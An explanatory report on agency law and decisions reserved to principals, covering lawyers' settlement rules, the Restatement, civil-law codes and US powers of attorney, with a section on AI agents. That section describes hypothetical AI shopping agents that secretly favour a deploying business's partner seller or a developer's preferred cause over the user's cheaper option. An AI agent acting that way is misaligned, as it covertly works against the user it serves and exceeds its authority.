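# Decisions the law reserves to principals, and what they imply for AI agents

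## Principals, agents and authority

Agency law allows one person (the agent) to act for another (the principal) and legally bind them. For example, a purchasing manager can sign contracts for a company, and a lawyer can negotiate for a client. But an agent can't make certain decisions, such as whether to settle a lawsuit, unless the principal has made the choice or specifically authorised it.

Suppose a saleswoman in Minnesota sues her former employer for $200,000 in unpaid commission. A week before trial, the employer's lawyer calls hers and offers $140,000 to end the case, with the offer open until that evening. Her lawyer has tried many similar claims, expects a jury to award less, and would like to accept immediately, but he may not. Rule 1.2 of the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* obliges him to "abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter".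 A client can authorise specific steps in advance and withdraw that authority at any time, but this client has neither decided whether to settle nor said what she would accept. The same sentence appears in the national model rule, which states adopt or alter, according to the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021).

The lawyer in this story is honest, and he may well be right about the jury. What he lacks is authority.

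### What an agent has power to do

American lawyers usually take their definitions of agency terms from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. It is not a statute, but courts rely on it. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, describes the differences between states as muted and finds that outcomes often match even in the seven states that have put many of their general agency rules into statutes.

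Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when one person (the principal) shows assent to another person (the agent) acting on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. The principal can be an individual or a body such as a company. The definition makes the relationship a fiduciary one, so the agent must put the principal's interests first. Acting for someone's benefit is not enough to make a person their agent. DeMott gives the example of *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), in which the sponsors of a successful California ballot measure tried to defend it in federal court after state officials declined to. The US Supreme Court held that the sponsors were not agents of the state or its citizens, because they owed California no fiduciary duty and nobody in California could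 tell them how to run the case.

Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. That belief must be based on what the principal has conveyed to the agent. A sincere but unreasonable belief is not enough, nor is a reasonable guess that nothing the principal said or did supports.

Actual authority is express when the principal told the agent to do something. Otherwise it is implied, and covers what is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives" (§ 2.02). Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of an agent sent across the country with a package, who may buy petrol on the principal's account without being told to. In another example, an agent whose job is to buy first-edition gaming books may sign a purchase contract, but has no authority to agree to a clause that sends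 the buyer's old, unrelated injury claims to arbitration (a private tribunal in place of a court). Similarly, in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a lawyer whom a client had engaged for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form, and the court held that he had no authority to sign it.

Rule 1.2 expressly gives the decision to settle to the client, so the saleswoman's lawyer cannot accept an offer based only on an inference about her wishes, however sensible. Under this general test alone, the lawyer could argue that accepting a good offer is incidental to her objective of getting her money. A decision like settlement, which a general grant of authority does not let the agent make alone, is a reserved decision.

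Under § 2.03, apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". A company that gives someone the title of vice-president of operations, with matching business cards and purchase orders, indicates to suppliers what she may sign. If the company has privately told her to sign nothing above $50,000, she lacks actual authority for a $60,000 order, but a supplier who doesn't know about the limit may still be able to hold the company to it. The agent's own claims cannot create apparent authority, because the third party's belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did. Dismissing the agent does not automatically end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority.

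So an agent can bind a principal to a deal the agent had no right to make. The saleswoman's lawyer accepted a settlement on his own, and whether the employer could hold her to it depends partly on apparent authority and partly on ratification, the principal's later approval of an unauthorised act.

The principal and agent owe each other duties that do not depend on what outsiders believe. Section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. More specific duties bar the agent from using the position to gain a material benefit from a third party, dealing with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, competing with the principal, and using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. Section 8.09 requires the agent to stay within actual authority and comply with the principal's lawful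 instructions. DeMott treats this duty of obedience as a distinguishing feature of agency. The principal can issue new instructions midway through the work, or end the agent's authority, even where doing so breaks a contract with the agent.

An agent can be loyal and still disobey. The saleswoman's lawyer wants only what is best for her, but he would still be breaking the rule if he accepted the offer for her, so his good faith does not help him. An agent can also be disloyal without disobeying. He could, for example, take a bribe to recommend an offer the client would have accepted anyway.

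### Means and objectives

Lawyers' rules divide the work between client and lawyer by separating objectives from means. In Minnesota, the client decides the objectives of the representation. The lawyer must consult the client about the means, and may take any action the client has impliedly authorised to carry out the representation.

Even the choice of witnesses, which seems clearly a question of means, can depend on what the client wants from the lawsuit. In the commission case, the best witness is a former colleague who saw the sales figures and still works for the employer. He may lose his job for testifying, and the saleswoman may care more about that than about the last $50,000 of her claim. If so, keeping him out of it is part of what she wants from the lawsuit. For a client with no feelings about the colleague, the same choice would be purely tactical. The lawyer can't tell which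 kind of client he has just from knowing that the decision is about calling a witness.

According to the Minnesota comments, clients "normally defer" to lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and on harm to third persons, such as the colleague. When the two still disagree about means, the rule deliberately prescribes no answer. They should look for a resolution both can accept, and if they find none, the lawyer may withdraw or the client may discharge him. Kansas gives the lawyer more control. Its rule, in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation*, has him consult the client about the means "which the lawyer shall choose to pursue". The American Bar Association conceded in its original comment on the model rule, quoted in the commentary *§4.3 RPC 1.2*, that a clear distinction between objectives and means "sometimes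 cannot be drawn".

That concession only partly weakens the rule, because besides drawing the distinction, the rule names particular decisions that belong to the client. The client decides whether to settle, and a criminal defendant in Minnesota also decides what plea to enter, whether to waive a jury and whether to testify. Waiving a jury is a tactical choice in the ordinary sense, and trial lawyers have firm views about it, but the decision is still the client's. For decisions the rule does not name, the lawyer still has to work out what the particular client wants.

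### Directors, who take no orders

Delaware corporate law, which governs many large American companies, does not fit the same pattern, because directors are not legally the agents of shareholders. Economists nonetheless routinely describe shareholders as principals and directors as their agents.

The Supreme Court of Delaware's *Arnold v. Society for Sav. Bancorp, Inc* (1996) arose from a bank merger. A shareholder had already shown that the document asking shareholders to approve the merger was misleading, but the company's charter protected the directors from paying damages for a good-faith mistake. He then tried to hold the company itself liable for their breach, arguing that a principal is liable for the wrongs of its agents. The court rejected this argument because an agent acts under the principal's control, whereas a board "controls the corporation, not vice versa". Directors therefore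 do not act as the corporation's agents in their ordinary service as directors.

Directors are not agents of the shareholders either. DeMott points out in *Shareholders as Principals* that they once came close, because shareholders at a general meeting could pass resolutions that bound the directors. American statutes ended this by giving managerial power directly to the board. She also explains that if each shareholder were a principal, any of them could revoke a director's authority at will, and a shareholder's death would end it. No supplier or lender could then safely rely on a director's word without checking with all the shareholders.

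A director also differs from an ordinary agent in being able to decide very little alone. Under the Delaware Code, the board normally acts by a majority vote of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. A chief executive, by contrast, is an agent of the company, and *Corporate Officers as Agents* (DeMott, 2017) describes the directors as acting as, or on behalf of, the principal in relation to her. In *Amalgamated Bank v. Yahoo! Inc.* (2016), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers must follow the board's directions and give it the information it needs.

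Usage is less consistent in California. *Worlds In Collision* (2011), a practitioner's article, argues that directors lack the essential features of agents but acknowledges that the state's courts repeatedly call them agents. California's indemnification statute also defines "agent" to include directors. The rest of this report uses "agent" in the strict sense, which excludes directors.

Company law also reserves some decisions, even though a board is the most independent of these representatives. A Delaware board takes no day-to-day instructions from shareholders, but as DeMott explains, it cannot complete certain fundamental transactions, such as a merger or a dissolution, without a shareholder vote. Wide discretion to run a business evidently does not include the power to end it or turn it into something else. Shareholders have less control over these decisions than a client has over a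 settlement, which she can order her lawyer to make. Delaware shareholders cannot start a merger by themselves because the statute requires the board to adopt a resolution first, so their power is closer to a veto.

### AI agents and their possible principals

An AI agent is software that takes steps on a person's or organisation's behalf with some discretion, such as comparing prices and placing an order, or negotiating with a supplier by email. Calling it an agent does not make it one in law. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) stress that software does not agree to act under someone's control in the way § 1.01 requires, and that the threat of liability, which disciplines human agents, does not affect it. They nevertheless think agency law is the best available guide to what people should expect of such systems. In both agency law and AI development, nobody can write down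 every limit in advance. The law fills the gap with implied authority, while AI developers try to fill it by training models to infer what users would want.

A harder puzzle is whom the AI agent works for. With the saleswoman's lawyer nobody has to ask. An AI agent may answer to several parties at once:

- The user asks for the task and lives with the result.
- The deploying business puts the system in front of users, and typically gives it standing instructions in a "system prompt" that the user does not see.
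- The developer trains the underlying model, and so fixes much of how it behaves before either of the others says a word.

Riedl and Desai show how these can conflict in a purchase. A user wants an item for under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the deploying business has an arrangement with that seller. The user gets what she asked for within her budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. In a variant, the developer's training leads the AI agent to pass over the cheapest seller for one that has pledged to help end animal cruelty. A human agent who did either of these things in secret would breach the duty of loyalty. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's published specification for its models, which Riedl and Desai examined, ranked users' instructions below those of the platform and the developer, so the user would not ordinarily prevail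 in such a conflict.

Agency law allows two or more people to appoint one agent for the same matter (§ 3.16). But an agent who acts for more than one principal in a transaction between them must tell each of them so, along with any other facts that would reasonably affect their judgement. A human agent who followed a hidden instruction to favour certain sellers would breach that duty.

The purchase could also be understood by treating the deploying business as the user's agent and the software as the business's tool. An agent's duties would then fall on someone who can pay damages. The business might not escape those duties by denying any agency in its terms of service, because DeMott reports that courts disregard such disclaimers when the agreement otherwise has the structure of an agency. However, the cases she cites concern firms acting for clients, and a shopping service over which the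 user has little control might not qualify as an agent.

Riedl and Desai are not very worried about AI agents that overspend, because card limits and identity checks stop many bad orders and a bank can often reverse a payment. They worry more about promises that an AI agent makes while negotiating, before any of those checks apply. A card limit also measures only money, so it would not detect an AI agent that stayed within budget but bargained away the thing its principal cared about.

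May an AI agent negotiating for someone ever concede that person's core objective, meaning what they ultimately want from its work, under a general instruction to get the best deal it can? The question is most acute for a value handshake, a hypothetical agreement in which rival superintelligent AIs merge into one system that pursues a weighted mix of their objectives.

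## Telling which decisions are reserved

An instruction to get the best deal available authorises an agent to do some things and not others. Which ones depends more on the kind of act than on how good the deal is, and there are four possible answers. The agent may act alone. The agent may need an express grant, meaning words of authority that name that kind of act. The principal may have to approve the particular transaction after learning its terms. Or no agent may do it, whatever the principal has signed. Courts have no single test that produces these answers, but the rules of several legal systems fit this order of questions:

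1. Does the law require the principal to do the act in person? Then no agent may do it.
2. Does a rule leave this choice to the principal each time it comes up, or does the agent have a personal stake in the transaction? Then the principal must approve that transaction, knowing its terms.
3. Is the act a gift, a sale or mortgage of land, or a side agreement with serious legal consequences? Then the agent needs an express grant.
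4. Is the act necessary or incidental to what the principal asked for? Then the agent may act alone. If it isn't, the agent again needs an express grant.

Whether the law lets a principal delegate a decision has to be settled before the wording of the authorisation is considered. A man can sign a paper that clearly authorises his sister to write his will for him, and the will she writes is still void. For some other decisions, a principal can give an agent authority through an express grant. Where the law allows it, a client can tell her lawyer in advance to accept any offer above $150,000, and he then doesn't have to call her about an offer of $160,000.

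### Incidental acts and side agreements

Most of what agents do is incidental to something the principal asked for. Under § 2.02 of the Restatement, the agent must read the principal's words as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, taking into account the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. Open Casebook applies this to a man who agrees to auction a friend's figurines. He may accept bids even though nobody told him he could, because he can't sell the figurines otherwise. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority* (2016) gives a similar rule used by international business lawyers, which extends authority to all acts reasonably necessary for the principal's purposes unless there are clear signs of a narrower grant.

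An agent's incidental act can have legal effects that the principal never thought about. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes *Dye v. Tamko Building Products* (2018), in which homeowners hired roofers, who ordered, opened and installed shingles. The packaging carried the manufacturer's terms, which required disputes to go to arbitration. The court held the homeowners to those terms because buying and opening the shingles was part of the job they had given the roofers.

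A comment to § 2.02, known as comment h, limits this kind of inference. Venters (2015), in *Extendicare Homes, Inc. v. Whisman*, quoted it in full when he wrote for the Kentucky Supreme Court in three nursing-home cases. Under the comment, a reasonable agent should assume that a general grant leaves out:

- crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as fraud);
- acts with no prospect of economic advantage for the principal, such as giving property away or letting someone use it for free;
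- acts whose legal consequences are "significant and separate from the transaction specifically directed by the principal", such as pledging the principal's property as security for a debt, or signing a document that concedes a lawsuit.

Express permission from the principal doesn't make a crime lawful and only makes the principal liable along with the agent, but it does resolve the other problems. The rule on gifts is strict. An agent who manages a woman's property can't treat her generosity elsewhere as permission to give some of it away. The comment leaves more to judgement on side agreements, where the agent should consider whether someone with the principal's interests and objectives would likely anticipate the act, given the instructions.

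The Kentucky cases show how hard that judgement can be. In February 2011 Van Buren Adams signed a power of attorney authorising his daughter, Belinda Whisman, to act for him. When he entered a nursing home about a month later, she signed the admission papers and a separate agreement to send any future claims against the home to arbitration. Under its terms, residents could be admitted without signing it. Adams died less than three months after moving in, and when his family sued, the home tried to enforce the agreement.

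His power of attorney let his daughter "institute or defend suits concerning my property or rights". Venters read this as covering whatever an actual lawsuit reasonably needs, including settling it or sending it to arbitration. But no claim existed when Whisman signed, so agreeing to arbitrate couldn't be incidental to one. In one of the companion cases, the home's owner argued that it would be absurd to let an agent sue but not settle. Venters agreed, but replied that arbitration only moves a dispute to another forum and doesn't end it as a settlement does.

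Venters went beyond an ordinary reading of the document in Olive Clark's case. Clark had authorised her daughter "to transact, handle, and dispose of all matters affecting me" in any possible way. Venters accepted that these words literally covered an arbitration agreement. He still refused to enforce it, because a court should not infer power to give up a constitutional right from general language. The rights here were access to the courts and trial by jury. He argued that nobody would read even a universal grant as letting an agent plead the principal guilty to a crime, consent to an arranged marriage for her or put her child up for adoption.

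The US Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision 7–1. According to SCOTUSblog's *Kindred Nursing Centers Limited Partnership v. Clark* (2017), the Court held that Kentucky's rule violated the Federal Arbitration Act by singling out arbitration agreements. Kagan (2017), who wrote the opinion, thought the comparison with arranged marriages and servitude was fanciful and showed hostility to arbitration. The Kentucky court had to enforce the Clark agreement because it had no other ground to refuse. It also had to reconsider the third document, in which Joe Wellner gave his wife narrower powers. Later in 2017, the Kentucky Supreme Court again held that Wellner's wording did not cover arbitration.

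The federal decision therefore leaves comment h intact, as long as courts apply it to arbitration as they would to any other subject. It also does not resolve Venters' examples as a matter of agency law. It is hard to believe that "all matters affecting me" includes choosing a husband for Olive Clark, and the reason can't be that she used too few words.

### General powers in civil-law codes

Civil-law countries put less weight on what a reasonable agent would infer. France has limited general grants of authority since 1804. The original text of article 1988 of its Civil Code, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), limits a mandate worded in general terms to acts of administration. Selling or mortgaging property, or performing any other act of ownership, requires an express mandate. French Business Law's *Article 1988 of the French Civil Code* gives the same rule.

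Administration means managing property without giving it up, such as by collecting rent, paying for repairs or renewing insurance. For people under guardianship, the French government's *Décret no 2008-1484 du 22 décembre 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008) distinguishes administration from disposal more precisely. It defines an act of disposal as one that substantially changes what the person owns, significantly reduces its capital value, or restricts the owner's rights for a long time.

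A 2016 reform added a parallel rule for representatives in general. Under *Article 1155 of the French Civil Code*, a general power covers only administration and conservatory acts (steps to preserve property, such as boarding up a broken window). A power for specified acts covers those acts and whatever is incidental to them. *Gestion immobilière*, a French commentary on property management, concludes that the 2016 rules mostly codified existing law. They did not replace the old rules; UNJF, a French university law course, treats representation and the contract of mandate as separate subjects, each with its own articles.

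France makes an exception for people planning for their own incapacity. Under *Article 490 of the French Civil Code*, a protection mandate made before a notary, even one written in general terms, covers every property act that a guardian could perform alone or with authorisation. Gifts still need a judge's permission. The exception makes sense because an incapacitated principal can no longer grant express authority when it is needed.

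Swiss law combines a general rule based on the nature of the business with a list of exceptions. Article 396 of the Code of Obligations, in Droit bilingue's *Loi fédérale du 30 mars 1911 complétant le code civil suisse* (1911), lets an agent perform the legal acts that the work requires, but requires special authority to settle a claim, agree to arbitration, take on liability under a bill of exchange (a tradable order to pay), sell or mortgage land, or make a gift.

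The Philippine list is much longer. Article 1878 of the Civil Code requires a special power for fourteen named kinds of act and for "any other act of strict dominion", meaning an act only an owner would normally do. The named acts include making gifts, transferring land, lending or borrowing money, leasing land for more than a year, forming a partnership, guaranteeing someone else's debt, and accepting or refusing an inheritance. The list also includes settling a claim and submitting it to arbitration, but under article 1880 a power to settle does not include a power to arbitrate. In Kentucky, Venters drew the same distinction from the ordinary meaning of the words.

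Nearly all of these rules cover land, gifts and arbitration, although French law does so partly through the general idea of ownership, and the Restatement does not mention land or arbitration by name. The Swiss and Philippine lists include settlement, whereas in Kentucky the power to sue includes the power to settle. The Philippine list also includes borrowing, partnerships and inheritances, which the Swiss list does not. The countries that made these lists evidently agreed on a small core, then added whatever had caused trouble locally or seemed important to the drafters.

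Legal systems disagree more deeply about whether broad wording can ever be enough to authorize a reserved decision. It was enough in Olive Clark's case, once the US Supreme Court had removed Kentucky's special rule. It wouldn't be in the Philippines, where article 1877 limits an agency in general terms to administration, even if the principal states that he withholds no power. A Philippine principal who wants her agent to sell land has to mention selling land.

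Article 161 of China's Civil Code bars any agent from performing acts that the principal must do personally because of a statute, an agreement between the parties or the nature of the act. American law also recognizes such acts. Under § 3.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent's performance of a non-delegable act does not count as performance by the principal. USLegal, a legal reference site, gives the example of testifying in court. An agent cannot do this for a witness, because a witness reports what she herself saw.

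Sometimes the law lets an agent carry out a choice that the agent may not make. In England, someone else can sign a will for the testator, but only in the testator's presence and at their direction. Montana lets some couples marry by proxy, with a stand-in speaking at the ceremony for a bride or groom who has already chosen their spouse.

### Reasons for reserving a decision

Comment h rests mainly on the idea that instructions are incomplete. Adams authorised his daughter to deal with his property and his lawsuits, but he probably never thought about arbitration clauses, so a court shouldn't pretend that he did. This explains why express authorisation is usually enough, but not why an agent can't make a woman's will for her even when she has written down every bequest she wants.

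The size of a transaction does not reliably show whether the law reserves the decision to the principal. Size could explain why an agent needs clear permission to sell a house, which is the largest thing most people own. But a purchasing manager can commit a company to millions of dollars' worth of steel under an ordinary job description, while an agent in Switzerland needs special authority to give away a second-hand bicycle.

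Whether an act can be undone does not reliably show whether the law reserves it to the principal. Adoption, the sale of a family home and the settlement of a lawsuit are irreversible and reserved. But a will can be revoked at any time before the person who made it dies, and the law guards it more strictly than a house sale. An agent who sells a lorry-load of ripe strawberries can't get them back, yet she needs no special permission if selling fruit is her job.

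An agent's conflicting interest is a different kind of reason to reserve a decision to the principal. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) contrasts two ways in which a principal can consent. For ordinary transactions, she consents in advance, and that consent remains in effect, binding her to a later contract even if she no longer wants it. General consent of this kind would be a poor way to consent to disloyalty, such as an agent selling the principal's painting to himself. Under § 8.06 of the Restatement, consent to disloyalty has to concern a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could reasonably expect. The agent must also deal fairly and disclose every material fact that he knows, or should know, would affect her judgement.

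DeMott's *Forum-Selection Bylaws Refracted Through an Agency Lens* gives the example of *Rural Metro*, a case about the sale of a company. The board had signed a letter that purported to accept its financial adviser's conflicts of interest, but the adviser hadn't told the board that it also planned to seek a role on the buyer's side. The court found the consent ineffective because the directors could not accept a conflict they didn't know about.

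This is a good reason for case-by-case approval, but it explains only some of the reserved decisions. A French agent needs an express mandate to sell a house even when the buyer is a stranger paying the full market price and the agent gains nothing except the usual fee.

Finally, some choices express what a person values, and nobody else can get them right by being better informed. Venters' examples of marriage and worship belong here, as does deciding who should inherit. Gifts partly belong here too, because an agent may know what a ring would sell for but not which niece should have it. Bills of exchange, which are on the Swiss list, are much harder to fit in, because people don't use them to express their convictions.

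The reasons call for different remedies, which may be why there are four answers rather than two. If the instructions didn't cover the decision, a clearer document fixes the problem. It doesn't fix a conflict of interest when the principal needs facts she didn't have when she signed. When the point of an act is that the person chooses for herself, giving the agent more information doesn't help. Size and irreversibility make a mistake more serious, but they don't favor one remedy over another.

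### Approval by a principal who knows less

Case-by-case approval divides a decision between two people. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen broke a decision into proposing, approving, carrying out and monitoring. They called proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and monitoring "decision control". They argued that when managers don't bear the main financial consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive tend to give management and control to different people. For example, a chief executive proposes and builds a new factory, while the board approves the plan and checks the results. The owner of a corner shop can do all four herself, because she bears the losses from her own mistakes.

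(Fama and Jensen's word for approval is "ratification", but they mean approval before the act. In agency law, ratification comes afterwards.)

Their argument supports separate approval when an agent risks someone else's money, but it doesn't show which acts need approval. Taken literally, it would require the driver in the earlier example to phone for permission to buy petrol. Approval takes time and attention, so somebody has to decide when it is worthwhile.

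Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled that problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what happens. A principal who has formal authority but knows nothing about the options will normally approve the agent's proposal, because she can't find a better one and picking at random could be disastrous. The agent then has real authority.

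In the model, the principal learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by working harder, at a cost. An informed principal picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely his interests match hers. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Before the cost of her own effort, she can therefore expect

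*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The agent gets a private benefit *b* from his favourite project. His search matters only when the principal hasn't already found her own favourite, which she does with probability *E*, so an extra unit of search effort *e* is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him. He therefore has less reason to search when she steps in more often with her own choice.

Suppose, for example, that the agent's cost of searching is *be*²/2, so that he chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. Let *B* equal 1 and *α* equal 0.9. If the principal informs herself 20% of the time, she can expect 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.78. If she does so 60% of the time, she can expect only about 0.74, even before subtracting the cost of her extra effort. With a less loyal agent, the comparison reverses. At *α* = 0.5, she can expect 0.52 if she informs herself 20% of the time and 0.68 if she does so 60% of the time.

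This is a good argument for letting a well-aligned agent handle routine business, and for not asking the principal to approve decisions she can't assess. A busy client who signs whatever her lawyer puts in front of her has formally approved the deal without judging it. For that reason, § 8.06 requires disclosure as well as consent, and case-by-case approval has to come after the principal learns the terms.

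The model is less helpful for the most serious decisions. It assumes that the agent's favourite project will, on average, leave the principal no worse off than doing nothing, but a bad settlement or merger can easily leave the principal worse off. It also assumes that an agent could in principle deliver the principal's benefit just as well, but part of what matters in a marriage or a will is that the person made the choice.

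### Six acts, sorted

The table gives the usual answer for an agent who holds only a general grant.

| Act | Usual answer | Basis and variations |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an ordinary bill | The agent may act alone | Incidental to managing the principal's affairs under § 2.02, and an act of administration in France |
| Selling a house | The agent needs an express grant | French, Swiss and Philippine codes; an American agent who only manages the house can't infer a power to sell it |
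| Agreeing to arbitrate future claims | The agent needs an express grant | Swiss and Philippine codes; in the United States, the agent may be able to accept a clause that comes with an authorised purchase, like the roofers' shingles |
| Settling a claim | The principal must approve the particular offer | Minnesota's rule for lawyers; special authority is enough in Switzerland and the Philippines |
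| Buying the principal's property for oneself | The principal must approve the particular sale | § 8.06, with full disclosure; consent to a type of sale that the principal could reasonably expect also works |
| Making a will | No agent may do it | In England someone else may sign, but only in the presence and at the direction of the person whose will it is |

Settlement is the least consistently reserved of the six decisions, because the rule depends on who the agent is. In Kentucky, a daughter whose power of attorney lets her bring lawsuits may also settle them, whereas the saleswoman's lawyer in Minnesota had to ask her first. The daughter may well be acting for a parent who is too ill to decide, while the lawyer can usually ask the client.

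## Powers of attorney and the acts they must name

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act in her place. English lawyers call the agent an attorney and American lawyers often say attorney-in-fact, but the agent needn't be a lawyer and is often a relative.

Some people sign a power of attorney for a single errand, such as completing a house purchase in another state. Others sign one in case they later become unable to manage their affairs. Because an agent acts under the principal's control, the agency ended at common law when the principal lost capacity, which was when she most needed help. According to *Ping v. Beverly Enterprises, Inc* (Abramson, 2012), a Kentucky Supreme Court decision, a 1969 model probate code introduced "durable" powers, which continue after the principal loses capacity, and every US state had passed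 a law allowing them by 1984. An agent under a durable power may act for years for someone who can't give instructions, object or dismiss the agent. The main limit on what the agent may do is then what the principal wrote beforehand.

### How the document works

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL), a body of lawyers whom the states appoint to draft model statutes, wrote the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). The Act binds nobody until a state enacts it. It covers property and money, and leaves medical decisions to other laws.

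The principal must sign the document or direct someone to sign it for her in her presence. Notarization is optional, but a bank will be more willing to accept a notarized document, because the Act protects people who rely on a power of attorney only if the signature was acknowledged before a notary or similar official. Unless the document provides otherwise, it takes effect immediately, remains valid if the principal becomes incapacitated, and doesn't expire with time. It ends when she dies or revokes it. If the agent is her spouse, the agent's authority normally ends when either of them files for divorce.

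A principal can grant authority one subject at a time. The Act defines thirteen subjects, such as real property, insurance, and claims and litigation, and mentioning one in the document is enough to grant all the authority in its definition. For real property, that ranges from making repairs and contesting taxes to selling, mortgaging and subdividing land. A principal can also authorise the agent to do all acts that she could do herself, but under § 201(c) this grant covers only the thirteen subjects and the incidental steps that each requires.

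### What a general grant leaves out

Under § 201(a), an agent may do the following only if the document expressly grants the authority:

- create, change or end a trust during the principal's lifetime;
- make a gift;
- create or change rights of survivorship, which pass a joint bank account, for example, to whichever owner lives longer;
- create or change a beneficiary designation, such as the name on a life-insurance policy;
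- delegate the agent's authority to someone else;
- give up the principal's right to payments as the survivor under a joint annuity or retirement plan;
- exercise powers that the principal holds on behalf of others, for example as a trustee, if the principal may delegate them;
- refuse property, such as an inheritance (an optional item, which a state can leave out).

NCCUSL explains the list by the risk these acts pose to the principal's property and to her estate plan, meaning her arrangements for who gets what when she dies. The risk to the estate plan explains more of the list than the risk to property does. Changing the beneficiary of a life-insurance policy doesn't make the principal any poorer, but it changes who receives the money when she dies. Selling her house or borrowing against it could ruin her, yet an ordinary general grant of authority covers both. The French and Philippine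 codes require express words for land sales, whereas the American drafters were more worried about who inherits.

The law restricts agents less under powers of attorney than it does in making wills. No agent may make a will for the principal, but an agent with the right express grants may change who will receive her insurance, retirement savings and joint accounts when she dies. These assets don't normally pass under a will, so if they make up most of her wealth, the agent can decide who gets most of what she leaves.

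Unless the document says otherwise, § 217 limits even an express grant of authority to make gifts. The agent may give each recipient no more than the annual exclusion from federal gift tax ($19,000 in 2025), or twice that if the principal's spouse agrees to share the gift for tax purposes. Each gift must also fit the principal's objectives as far as the agent knows them. If the agent doesn't know them, the gift must be in the principal's best interest, based on factors such as her future needs, taxes, eligibility for public benefits and history of giving.

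Section 201(b) also bars an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant from using the power to give herself, or anyone she is legally obliged to support, an interest in the principal's property. This applies even if she has express authority to make gifts, unless the document lifts the restriction. A wife with gift-making authority can therefore continue the couple's yearly presents to the family, but a neighbour with the same authority can't write himself a cheque. The line is crude, because it exempts an estranged son but not a devoted sister or an unmarried partner of thirty years.

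Before NCCUSL drafted the Act, an editorial board for uniform trust and estate laws surveyed practitioners. It sent questionnaires to the probate and elder-law sections of every state bar, the fellows of a national college of trust and estate lawyers, and several other professional groups and mailing lists, and received 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. More than 70% of respondents agreed on each of eleven points, including that a statute should require express authority for gifts, contain safeguards against abuse, and let the principal change the default standard for the agent's fiduciary duties.

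This is decent evidence of what specialists wanted from a statute, but NCCUSL gives no response rate, and the respondents were lawyers, who may not want what their clients want. Gifts are the only act on the § 201(a) list that the eleven points mention. For trusts, survivorship rights and beneficiary designations, NCCUSL relies on a growing number of state statutes, citing California, Kansas, Missouri and Washington.

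The same respondents wanted penalties for people who refuse to honour a valid power of attorney, which agents often complain that banks do. Under § 120, a bank that wrongly refuses an acknowledged power may have to pay the legal costs of an agent who takes it to court. In return, the bank does not have to investigate the agent. Section 119 protects it if it accepts an acknowledged power in good faith, unless it actually knows the agent is exceeding her authority.

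Under this arrangement, much of the principal's protection depends on what happens when she signs. NCCUSL's optional form lists the § 201(a) powers in a separate part, with a warning that they could significantly reduce her property or change who receives it at her death. She must initial each power she wants to grant. This makes it harder to grant these powers by accident, but it can't do much for a principal who initials every line because she feels pressured by the agent sitting next to her.

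### One document, four acts

Suppose Helen signs a document authorising her sister Ruth to do all acts that Helen could do. The document contains no special instructions, and their state has enacted the Act unchanged. After Helen has a stroke, Ruth pays Helen's bills, sells her house, gives $5,000 to Helen's nephew Daniel, and changes the beneficiary of Helen's life insurance.

Ruth's payments from Helen's account to the electricity company and the care home are valid because Helen's general grant includes banking and maintaining her usual standard of living.

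The house sale is also valid, because the definition of authority over real property includes selling. Ruth still owes Helen duties when she sells. If she knows that Helen's will leaves the house to a friend, § 114 requires her to try to preserve that plan, but only as far as is consistent with Helen's best interest. If Helen needs the money for her care, Ruth has a good reason to sell.

The gift to Daniel fails, whatever its size, because Helen never expressly authorised gifts. If she had initialled the line authorising them on the form, $5,000 would be well below the cap, but Ruth would still have to consider whether Helen would want Daniel to have it. The restriction in § 201(b) could also apply, because Ruth is not Helen's ancestor, spouse or descendant. If Daniel, who is Ruth's son, is still a child whom she must legally support, Helen would have had to lift that restriction as well.

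The answer changes if Daniel is an adult student whose tuition Helen has been paying for two years. The Act's definition of personal and family maintenance covers education for people the principal has customarily supported. Ruth has that authority under the general grant, and § 213 exempts it from the express-grant rule for gifts and from the cap. She could therefore pay Daniel's $25,000 tuition bill, even though she could not give him a $50 birthday present.

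The change of beneficiary also fails. Suppose the policy names a former business partner whom Helen hasn't spoken to in years, and Helen often told Ruth that she meant to replace him with her goddaughter. Ruth is probably right about what Helen wants, but she has no power to make the change. Under a 1988 uniform statute, authority over insurance included naming the beneficiary, but NCCUSL deliberately took that out in 2006.

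Ruth may, however, surrender the policy to the insurer for its cash value, again subject to her duty to preserve Helen's estate plan where that serves Helen's interests. The money would then go to Helen, and the former partner would get nothing. The Act therefore keeps Ruth from choosing a new beneficiary but does not guarantee the former partner a payout. Helen could approve Ruth's choice of a new beneficiary herself if she recovered.

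### Kentucky's arbitration cases

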